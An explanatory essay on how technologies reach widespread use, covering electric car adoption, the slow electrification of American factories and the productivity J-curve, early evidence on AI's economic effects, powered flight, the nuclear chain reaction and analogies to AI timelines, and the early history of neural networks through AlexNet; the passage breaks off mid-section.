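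The effect of the American tax credit is harder to assess. After the credit ended in September 2025, fourth-quarter sales were 45% lower than a year earlier, but sales in the first three quarters had been almost 15% higher. If 2024 sales were spread evenly over the year, the earlier gain was about as large as the later loss. People buying earlier to get the credit could explain almost all of the drop, which is therefore weak evidence about the credit's lasting effect.

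Regulation may lead carmakers to cut prices or introduce cheaper models to avoid a penalty. The European Union tightened its limits on new cars' carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. European sales of electric cars then rose more than 30% after three years of near stagnation, and the average price of battery-powered cars fell for the first time in years. The timing supports the IEA's view that the limits caused much of the increase, although Italy, Poland and Spain also offered purchase subsidies that year. In the United States, Congress ended the penalties for missing fuel economy standards in the same law that ended the tax credit, so it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes.

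Tariffs determine whether buyers can get the cheapest cars. The IEA puts production costs in China about 35% below those in advanced economies. In Mexico, Chinese battery-powered cars cost 10% less than the average petrol car in 2025, and the electric share rose from about 2% to more than 7% in a year. Mexico then imposed a 50% tariff from January 2026. The United States has charged 100% on Chinese electric cars since 2024, which keeps nearly all of them out. India charges up to 110% on imported cars, and its electric share was nearly 4%. Chinese competition also gives the local carmakers that face it more reason to cut their own prices.

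Charging points are the main thing electric cars depend on outside the car itself. The average battery-powered car can travel almost 380 km, and in many countries the average daily drive is about 40 km, so someone who can charge at home rarely needs a public charger. In Japan, where many people live in apartments with little private parking, electric cars had less than 3% of the market despite subsidies. The IEA blames the lack of parking and chargers, as well as Japanese carmakers' long concentration on hybrids. Counting chargers in each country can't show how much access to charging affects sales, because companies install chargers where there are already electric cars. Comparing households with and without their own parking space in the same city would be more informative, since they face the same battery prices, taxes and choice of cars.

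## Electric motors in factories

American manufacturers began driving machinery with electric motors in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electricity from a central power station. In 1909 steam still supplied about two-thirds of their machine power. Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite this delay. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990), their usual source, compares it with the spread of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David thought an observer in 1900 might have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generated electricity.

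The figures in the table come from Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The shares are of total horsepower for driving machinery, and the productivity columns are indexes that start at 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors | Steam | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 78% | 127 | 78 |
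| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 41% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 18% | 322 | 75 |

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) puts electric motors at 11% in 1904 and still at 86% in 1939. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore took more than 35 years, compared with roughly ten for digital cameras.

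### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned a metal shaft, about three inches thick, that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor. Leather belts carried the power from this shaft to shorter ones and then to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and that one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

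At first, owners replaced only the engine. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, turned the old shafts that drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor stayed the same.

Other owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could switch off a group that was not in use, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved at most 0.75% of total costs. Some buyers wanted electricity for other reasons. In 1893, a South Carolina mill accepted General Electric's bid, even though it was the most expensive, for a system that was expected to produce less dirt and no sparks in air full of lint.

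The large gains came from putting a motor on each machine, which was called unit drive. Without shafts overhead, a manufacturer could place machines in the order the work was done, move heavy pieces with overhead cranes and let in daylight through the roof. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey. A fault stopped only one machine, and operators could control each machine's speed more precisely. The Government Printing Office added 40 presses without enlarging its building.

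In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports that factories with electric motors often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The reports came from keen early users and people who sold electrical equipment, so the average gain was probably smaller. The gain did not depend on saving energy. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

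### Why owners waited

Engineers were describing the main benefit by 1901, but unit drive became the usual system only after the First World War. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough. Replacing one early would have lost money, so its owner was right to keep it, just as a small farmer was right not to buy a reaper.

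Old factories cannot fully explain why group drive persisted. By Devine's figures, the capital used in manufacturing more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so at least two-thirds of the 1919 stock was new since 1899. Many manufacturers bought new equipment in those years and still chose group drive.

Cost was one reason factories were slow to adopt unit drive. A motor that drove a group of machines needed only enough power for their average load, because they rarely all worked hard at once. With unit drive, each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Horsepower figures for the 1920s therefore exaggerate how many factories were switching to electricity. Toolmakers were also slow to adapt. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had modified only 30% of their models for unit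 drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.

The supply of electricity improved more predictably. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, leaving it at about a fifth of its 1892 level. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919, and generated the rest. Cheap power from a utility was most useful to small firms that could not afford a generating plant. For a large manufacturer, power was at most 3% of total costs, so a further fall in its price could hardly justify a new factory.

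The need to reorganise factories was probably what most limited the gains from electric motors. Manufacturers had to work out new layouts, redesign jobs and train staff, and no price series measured how fast they were learning to do this. Detroit Edison saw a business opportunity. Buying a motor did not by itself raise output, so from 1905 the company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them free of charge.

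British experience supports this explanation. British factories began using electricity later than American ones but used it about as widely by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright think the British factories caught up quickly because they could copy methods Americans had developed by trial and error. But Britain also built most of its national power grid between 1929 and 1933, so cheap electricity arrived at about the same time as the copied methods.

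### How much electricity explains of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturers increased their output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and 8% more capital. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. This growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise more in industries that electrified more.

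David's 1990 paper uses a statistical comparison of industries to attribute about half of the acceleration to the growth of motors on the factory floor. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by about 76% over the decade. If every factory had switched to unit drive in that decade and gained the 20 to 30% that Crocker reported, the switch would account for between a third and just under half of the rise. This is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since some factories had switched earlier and others never did.

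The timing does not fit the electrical explanation well. Motors' share rose 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, more than in any other decade, but output per hour grew only 12%, the slowest rate in the table. David argues that most factories still used group drive, so they had added motors without changing how they worked. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which system.

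Mass immigration from Europe also ended after the war, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, workers changed jobs less often, and Ford's assembly-line methods spread. David and Wright believe that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. In Britain, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the war. This acceleration was much smaller than the American one, although British industry faced an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets.

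### From dynamos to computers

David drew a more general lesson about timing: a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after half of production uses it. Suppose it cuts an adopter's costs by a share s, and D is the share of production that has adopted it. Average cost is then 1 − sD, and productivity grows at the rate

s × (dD/dt) / (1 − sD).

On a logistic curve, adoption is fastest at D = 50%. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at D = 54% if the technology saves a quarter of costs. In 1990 computers supplied only about 14% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment, so David thought it was too soon to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity.

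Triplett (1998) doubted that electricity was a useful comparison for computers. According to David, one of his objections was that computer prices had fallen far faster than electricity prices. David replied that software had absorbed much of the extra computing power. He cited an estimate that the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, close to the 7% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948. The difference in prices also matters less if reorganisation sets the pace.

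The productivity surge that David had considered possible did then arrive, but it was fairly short. Syverson (2017) calculates that American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3% a year over the following decade. Still, Econlib (2007) cites a calculation by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that information technology had contributed at least as much to American growth over 25 years as electricity had over a comparable period. David and Wright had warned against using the dynamo's curve to predict the computer's, because the path would depend on decisions that firms and governments had not yet made.

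### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) gives the modern version of David's argument. Firms that adopt a technology such as AI must also invest in training, new processes and custom software. National accounts miss much of this investment because it produces nothing that the firm sells.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. For two years it assigns ten of them to redesigning the work, so output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by 10%. In the third year they return to production, and the better process raises output to 105, so measured productivity rises by 17%. In the first two years the firm was also building a valuable asset, the better process, so it was never really less productive. The later rise is exaggerated because part of the new output is a return on that asset. Plotted over time, measured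 productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

For a whole economy, a simplified version of the relationship is

measured growth = true growth − v(n − y) + s(u − x).

Here v is hidden investment's share of total output, and n − y is how much faster hidden investment grows than measured output. The symbol s now stands for the share of income that hidden capital earns, not the cost saving above, and u − x is how much faster that capital grows than other inputs. Early on, hidden investment grows quickly but little hidden capital exists, so the first correction is larger and measured growth is too low. Later, hidden investment levels off while firms use the capital they have built up, and measured growth is too high.

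Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If firms with an extra dollar of computers are worth several dollars more, the difference may be the value of the training and processes that go with them. After adding this investment to output and the resulting capital to inputs, they find that American total factor productivity was 11.3% higher than the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism, and well-managed firms may simply buy more computers.

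Even if those figures are right, they do not explain the slowdown after 2004. The gap between 11.3% and 15.9% amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of missed growth a year, while growth in output per hour fell by 1.5 points. Triplett had made a similar point about the 1970s slowdown, arguing that measurement error can explain slower growth only if the error gets worse.

### Early evidence on AI

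The newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* applied David's argument in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The most direct evidence of a J-curve comes from older forms of AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 and found that adopting AI reduced productivity and profits in the short run, mainly at older businesses. Businesses that had adopted it before 2017 later grew faster, but this comparison includes only those that survived, so it probably overstates AI's benefits.

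*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70% of firms in a four-country survey used AI, but more than 80% saw no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers fit the bottom of a J-curve and a technology with modest benefits equally well. Evidence that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation would favour the J-curve.

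Brynjolfsson thinks the rise may have begun. In the *Financial Times* in February 2026, he estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. One good year is weak evidence, particularly as he made the estimate before fourth-quarter output figures were available.

The main objection to the electrical analogy is that AI needs no new building. Anyone with a computer can start using it, and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found that Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. But fast adoption may only be equivalent to replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the researchers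 found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours.

AI might also do some of the reorganising. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI system trained on past conversations. With the system, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. Agents with two months' experience who used the system did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The system had apparently passed on some of the best agents' methods, which was part of a trainer's job in an electrified factory.

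The agents kept the same jobs in the same organisation, so the study shows faster training, not a redesign of the firm. If AI can also pass working methods from one company to another, most firms might adopt new methods as quickly as British manufacturers adopted American ones. A firm would still have to work out the better methods first, unless AI could do that too.

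## Powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction

Electric motors worked in the 1880s but took decades to change factories. Writers on AI also cite two cases in which the capability seemed to arrive suddenly. On 17 December 1903, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane, ten weeks after *The New York Times* had suggested that this would take at least a million years. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford had called atomic power "moonshine". Engines had been improving for a century before the first flight, whereas the chain reaction depended on uranium fission, which was unknown in 1933.

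### What the Wright brothers needed

The engine power that an aeroplane needs in level flight is

P = W × V / (R × e),

where W is its weight, V is its speed through the air, R is the ratio of lift to drag, and e is the share of the engine's power that the propeller turns into useful thrust. With its pilot, the Wrights' 1903 aeroplane weighed about 340 kg, and it flew at about 13.5 metres a second. If R was 6 and e was 75%, it needed about 13 horsepower. With a propeller that was only 50% efficient, it would have needed 20. Good wings and propellers could therefore make up for a weak engine, but the pilot still needed a way to keep the machine level.

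| Component | What others had supplied | What the Wrights added |
|---|---|---|
| Lift data | Tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal | Wind-tunnel tests of up to 200 small wing shapes in 1901 |
| Propeller | Ship propellers, with little usable theory | Blades designed as rotating wings, using the wind-tunnel data |
| Three-axis control | Rudders and elevators | Wings that twisted to control roll, combined with a rudder and an elevator by 1902 |
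| Engine | Car engines and new aluminium alloys | Their own light design, which their mechanic Charlie Taylor built |

Only the engine came mainly from another industry. According to *1903 Engine*, the brothers wanted an engine that produced at least 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 91 kg. They asked many carmakers, according to NASA's *powered aircraft*, but nobody sold what they needed. An acquaintance at a local foundry suggested aluminium, which Benz and Daimler were already using for engine blocks in Germany. Taylor worked from rough sketches and had the engine ready for its first run on 12 February 1903, according to Museums Victoria.

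Two inventors had more money and more powerful engines than the Wright brothers. Hiram Maxim, who had invented a machine gun, built a steam-powered aeroplane weighing more than three tonnes and ran it along rails in England in 1894. It lifted hard enough to break a guard rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, received $50,000 from the War Department, according to Monash University. His machine snagged on its launching gear and fell into the Potomac River on 7 October 1903, and it failed again on 8 December.

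| Engine | Horsepower | Weight | Watts per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 (two steam engines) | About 360 | Roughly 900–1,300 kg with boiler and water | 200–300 |
| Langley, 1903 (petrol) | 52 | About 94 kg with cooling water | About 410 |
| Wright, 1903 (petrol) | 12.5 | About 91 kg | About 100 |

The Wright figures come from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, which also reports that the engine briefly produced 16 horsepower after starting. Museums Victoria gives a weight of 63.5 kg and a little over 11 horsepower, which would raise the ratio to about 130 watts per kg. By either set of figures, the Wrights' engine had the least power for its weight of the three. They succeeded because their wings and propellers needed less power and because they had learned to control a glider in hundreds of flights in 1902.

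The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds and covered 260 metres. According to NASA, they had solved all the remaining problems by 1905, when Wilbur flew 39 km in about 39 minutes. *Wright Engines & Props* puts their propellers' efficiency at 78%, compared with 82–83% for modern ones. Once an aeroplane could fly, its makers could quickly add power. *1904-05 Wright Engines* records that the brothers' engine by 1905 produced 18 to 25 horsepower and weighed about 82 kg, and *In Depth* describes a later Wright engine that produced 35 horsepower at the same weight.

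### A million years, or 69 days

*The New York Times* published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* two days after Langley's October failure. The editorial supposed that evolution might need 1,000 years to give easy flight to a bird that started with rudimentary wings, and 10,000 for one that started with none. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years, if they could also overcome the limits on the strength of materials for their weight. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* (2019), from the aviation enthusiasts' association EAA, counts 69 days from the editorial to the Wright brothers' flight. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts that a week before the flight, the newspaper advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money.

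The astronomer Simon Newcomb had made a more careful argument. He considered it proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted him in 1911, just after Harry Atwood had flown that route in stages. Newcomb wrongly assumed that the engines and wings he knew about were close to the best possible. Even the inventors could not judge how near they were to success. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding, that people would not fly for fifty years.

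Ordinary people waited much longer for air travel. The first scheduled aeroplane service opened in Florida on 1 January 1914 and carried about 1,200 passengers, usually one at a time, before closing four months later. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and first carried more than a million in a year in 1938. Worldwide, the annual number of passengers rose from about 9 million in 1945 to 106 million in 1960, 310 million in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Around 1971, 68 years after the first flight, only about half of American adults had ever flown.

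Airlines needed airports, as well as pressurised cabins, radar and jet engines, which governments had developed largely for war. Armies needed much less. The countries fighting in the First World War built roughly 200,000 aircraft, even though they were dangerous and carried almost nothing, because generals put a high value on seeing behind enemy lines.

### Kokotajlo's analogy with the brain

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) compares the first flight with the development of transformative AI. Much of the essay is a dialogue between Shorty, who expects such AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. Longs lists differences between brains and artificial neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers, loosely modelled on brain cells. Kokotajlo then imagines Longs in the late 1800s, making matching arguments against flying machines. For example, Longs argues that birds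 flap, heal and soar for hours in ways that nobody yet understands.

Shorty's first premise is that progress depends mainly on a few key variables. For flight, the variable was an engine's power-to-weight ratio, and people flew around the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo guessed this before he had the data, and an assistant's graph of historical engines then supported his guess. For AI, the variables are the size of a neural network and how long developers train it. The equivalent milestone is enough computing power to train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

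The second premise is that a surplus of the key variable makes the design problem easier. With a hundred times the power, inventors could have used simpler and less efficient designs, so they would have needed fewer insights to find one that worked. Kokotajlo does not claim that enlarging a failed design will make it work. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, for example, would still have failed with that much power.

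The third premise is that evolution produces complicated, efficient organs whether or not a simple, wasteful design would work. A brain ten times as large would use far more energy and make birth harder, so evolution favoured clever shortcuts over size. By Bayes' rule, observing a complex brain should barely change estimates of how hard AI is to build, because the brain would look much the same whether AI was easy or hard to build. The *Times* editorial made a similar mistake when it used the time evolution might need to estimate how long engineers would take.

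Kokotajlo therefore rejects arguments of the form "the brain has property X, we can't reproduce X, so transformative AI is far away". Simple Heart's *Why Brains Beat AI* makes this kind of argument against his later forecasts, citing the brain's complexity, plasticity and social learning. To persuade him, such an argument would have to show that X is necessary and that developers won't find it soon after reaching the milestone.

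He sketches how someone might do this for learning from few examples. They could argue that an AI running a company would have little relevant data to learn from, and that larger networks might never learn efficiently enough without new ideas. He calls this a good argument but is not yet convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight control would take decades.

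The essay gives no date for transformative AI. Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence that the brain-sized milestone matters, and he leaves "size" and "training time" undefined. He argues that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which the first flight happened.

### Objections to the analogy

The engines in the table above fit that claim only loosely. Power-to-weight ratio explains why nobody flew in 1850 much better than it explains why the Wrights flew in 1903. Maxim's engines had at least twice the Wrights' ratio nine years before they flew, although his engines used a great deal of water and fuel. Bird muscle is a vague benchmark, since estimates range from roughly 100 watts per kg in steady flight to several hundred in a short burst. Engines reached the lower figure by 1894 at the latest, and some small aeroplane engines were still below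 the higher one in 1910.

*brains planes blimps and algorithms* emphasises the Wright brothers' research instead. They watched birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. Maxim and Langley had more powerful engines but had not solved control, which supports this account. But Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian working in Paris, flew 220 metres in November 1906 with a 50-horsepower engine and poor control. Europeans had heard something of the Wrights' gliders by then, so his case was not fully independent. His flight still suggests that without the Wrights, somebody with a stronger engine would have flown within a few years, so Kokotajlo is probably right about the decade.

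His example of power replacing insight was less successful. He described a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip, and expected its low centre of gravity to keep it stable. Readers pointed out that hanging the weight below the rotors does not stabilise a craft, and he conceded the mistake. Modern drones with several rotors do fly in this crude way, but even with ample power they need motion sensors and a fast processor to correct their balance continually.

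A more general objection is that flight may be an unusually favourable example. One reader suggested fusion power, where Shorty could have said that temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas were the key variables and that stronger magnets would resolve the details. Physicists have worked on fusion since the 1950s without building a commercial power station. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be easier to achieve.

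Kokotajlo wanted to know whether flight was typical of machines with a biological counterpart. The digital camera suggests that it isn't. The human retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, while the cameras that opened the consumer market had about 300,000 pixels. If the right comparison is the roughly 1 million fibres in the optic nerve, the cameras were much closer to the eye, but nobody could have known in advance which number to use. The same problem is larger for brains. If plausible estimates of the computing power equivalent to a brain differ by a factor of 10,000, and available computing power doubles every two years, computers could match the brain's computing power at any point in a 27-year period.

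### From moonshine to the bomb

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, had good reason to dismiss atomic power. In 1932 two of his colleagues at Cambridge had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released much more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford told a scientific meeting on 11 September 1933 that anyone who expected power from such a process was talking "moonshine". He may have been less certain in private. Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, later recalled Rutherford advising him to keep an eye on the subject.

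Szilard, who was in London, read about the speech the next day. A nucleus repels protons because both have a positive charge, but it does not repel neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. The number of split nuclei would double with each generation, and 81 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235. In a bomb, a generation takes about ten billionths of a second, so all 81 take less than a millionth of a second.

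But he did not know of an element that would do this. He investigated beryllium and indium without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent on the idea secret, to say that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were finishing a paper showing that uranium broke into much lighter elements when neutrons struck it. This process, fission, provided what Szilard's idea lacked.

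| Event | Date | Time since Rutherford's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain-reaction idea | 12 September 1933 | 1 day |
| Discovery of fission | December 1938 | 5 years 3 months |
| First nuclear reactor, Chicago | 2 December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
| First atomic bomb test, New Mexico | 16 July 1945 | 11 years 10 months |

Physicists could have discovered fission sooner. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof, and her paper had little influence. The experiment and the correct explanation were both available for four years before anyone connected them.

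Progress was much faster after the discovery of fission. Ord counts only two people who had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard wanted to persuade the others to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. By April, Joliot-Curie's team had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

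Experts still disagreed about whether a nuclear chain reaction would work. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of a book about the dangers of AI, recounts that Fermi first responded to Szilard's warning with "Nuts!" When a colleague asked what he meant, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at perhaps 10%. The article criticises people who now construct good scientific reasons for his dismissal, because those reasons would have led him to a false conclusion.

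From 1941, physicists could measure how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's group built a series of test piles from graphite and uranium, and their estimates of k for a very large pile rose from about 0.87 in 1941 to just over 1 in the summer of 1942, mostly because suppliers learned to make purer materials. The Chicago reactor reached 1.0006 that December. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same website, explains that a further increase of about 0.65% would have made the reactor explode. Fermi and his colleagues had worked this out beforehand and stopped well short of it.

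The bomb then depended mostly on money and industry. The American programme spent three years under a poorly run committee before it received full political support. Ord calculates that it spent about $15 million in those years and $1.8 billion in the next three. He represents the project as a diagram of parts, some of which were all necessary and some of which were alternatives. In the notation of the weakest-link model, a simplified version is

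T = max(science, commitment, min(uranium bomb, plutonium bomb)),

where each name stands for the date on which that part was ready. The project needed the science and the commitment but only one of the two bombs. Forecasting from a single route is therefore likely to give a date that is too late. If two routes have independent, normally distributed dates with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 years, the earlier one arrives on average 2.8 years before the mean. The United States pursued both bombs and finished them within three days of each other.

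It also tried several methods of separating uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Engineers abandoned the centrifuge during the war, but with fairly minor changes, small teams later made it about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Civilian nuclear power took longer to develop. A reactor first supplied a public grid in 1954, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s.

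### Russell's use of the episode

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied this history to AI in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. Some participants thought human-level AI might be centuries away. Russell replied that someone may see how to do something within hours of an authority calling it impossible. He argued that people should take a risk this serious into account if there is a convincing argument that it is possible, but he did not claim that the history proved AI would be dangerous.

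One objection is that people remember the episode because it was surprising. Experts have also dismissed many ideas that did fail, such as perpetual-motion machines, but few writers repeat those stories. Experts have been too optimistic as well. In 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of British fusion research, suggested that commercial fusion power might be 20 years away. One famous case cannot show how often experts are wrong, and neither can Branwen's examples, which came mostly from ideas that later succeeded.

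This reply does not refute Russell's main point, because one example is enough to show that a confident dismissal can be wrong. But the example is less dramatic than it sounds. Szilard had the idea within a day, but for another five years he had no material in which it would work. The speech prompted the idea, so the short gap between them was not a coincidence. Someone who acted on Rutherford's advice in 1933 would have had more than nine years before the first reactor, including nearly four after the discovery of fission.

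### Trends and discoveries

In Kokotajlo's analogy, the component limiting AI is a quantity that engineers can measure and improve, as they improved engines, while in Russell's it is an idea or a fact that nobody has yet found. Flight also needed a discovery, because somebody had to work out how to control the aircraft, and the reactor also needed a measurable improvement in the purity of graphite, whose effect on k physicists could track. But before December 1938, nobody could have used charts of proton beams or laboratory budgets to predict when fission would be discovered, or even that it existed.

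A forecaster faces less uncertainty about when a steadily falling price will reach a threshold than about when a discovery will be made. If a component's price falls by 16% a year, as battery packs did, and the forecaster misjudges the required price by a factor of two, the date will be wrong by about four years. The estimate also usually improves as the price approaches the threshold. A discovery with a constant annual rate of 0.1 has an average wait of ten years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it takes less than 13 months and the same chance that it takes more than 23 years. After ten years without success, the average remaining wait is still ten years. If researchers doubt that there is anything to discover, a long failure should make them more pessimistic, so their forecasts may be most pessimistic just before they succeed, as Szilard's was.

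A forecaster who cannot predict when a discovery will happen can still check which other components would be ready for it. In 1939 laboratories already had neutron sources, radiation counters and trained physicists, so scientists around the world could confirm fission within weeks. Most of the time between the discovery and the bomb was spent producing tonnes of pure graphite and building a factory for separating uranium, neither of which the laboratories had.

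## Neural networks from 2012 to 2026

Most of the training methods behind today's AI had been published by 1989, but few AI researchers relied on them before 2012. As with the digital camera, an early design became practical only after other people had developed the necessary parts for other reasons. The computing power came from graphics cards made for video games, and the training pictures were photographs that millions of people had posted on the internet, many of them taken with digital cameras.

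### Three components and a contest

A neural network has layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes a number to the next layer. Training means finding weights that produce the right answers.

The usual method is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, after others had worked out versions of it. The program compares the network's answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It adjusts every weight slightly:

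new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 10, the network outputs 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 3.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Large networks repeat this for millions of weights and examples.

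In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. This kind of network slides a small grid of weights across the picture, so the same weights can detect an edge or a curve anywhere. A 5 × 5 grid has 25 weights, while connecting one unit to every pixel of a 256 × 256 picture takes 65,536. Banks later used such networks to read cheques, a task simple enough for the computers of the 1990s.

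The second component was the graphics processor. A game has to do similar calculations for millions of pixels many times a second, so graphics cards contain hundreds of simple processors that work in parallel. A neural network's calculations are also mostly simple multiplications that a computer can do in parallel. But until 2007, programmers had to translate any non-graphics problem into graphical operations before a card could work on it (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). In 2007 the card maker Nvidia released CUDA, a general programming language for its cards.

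The third was labelled data. In 2009 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures from the internet. They had paid thousands of people online to check what each picture showed. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton combined all three components in *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*. They trained a convolutional network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet, on 1.2 million pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards sold to gamers. Their winning entry in that year's contest averaged several networks, some of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. Its top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, compared with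 26.2% for the runner-up. Without the networks trained on extra pictures, the error was 16.4%.

The winning error had fallen by 2.4 percentage points the year before, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet's improvement of 10.5 points equaled more than four years of progress at that rate, although a single year's change is weak evidence of a trend. Other teams quickly adopted the approach, and the winning error fell by at least a quarter every year until it reached 3.6% in 2015.

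### Which component had been limiting

AlexNet combined several improvements, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered most. The experiment by Cireşan and colleagues two years earlier is more informative because they kept the old training method, standard backpropagation. They trained plain networks, without convolution, to read the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection that researchers had used since 1998. The main change was a graphics card, which ran the training calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

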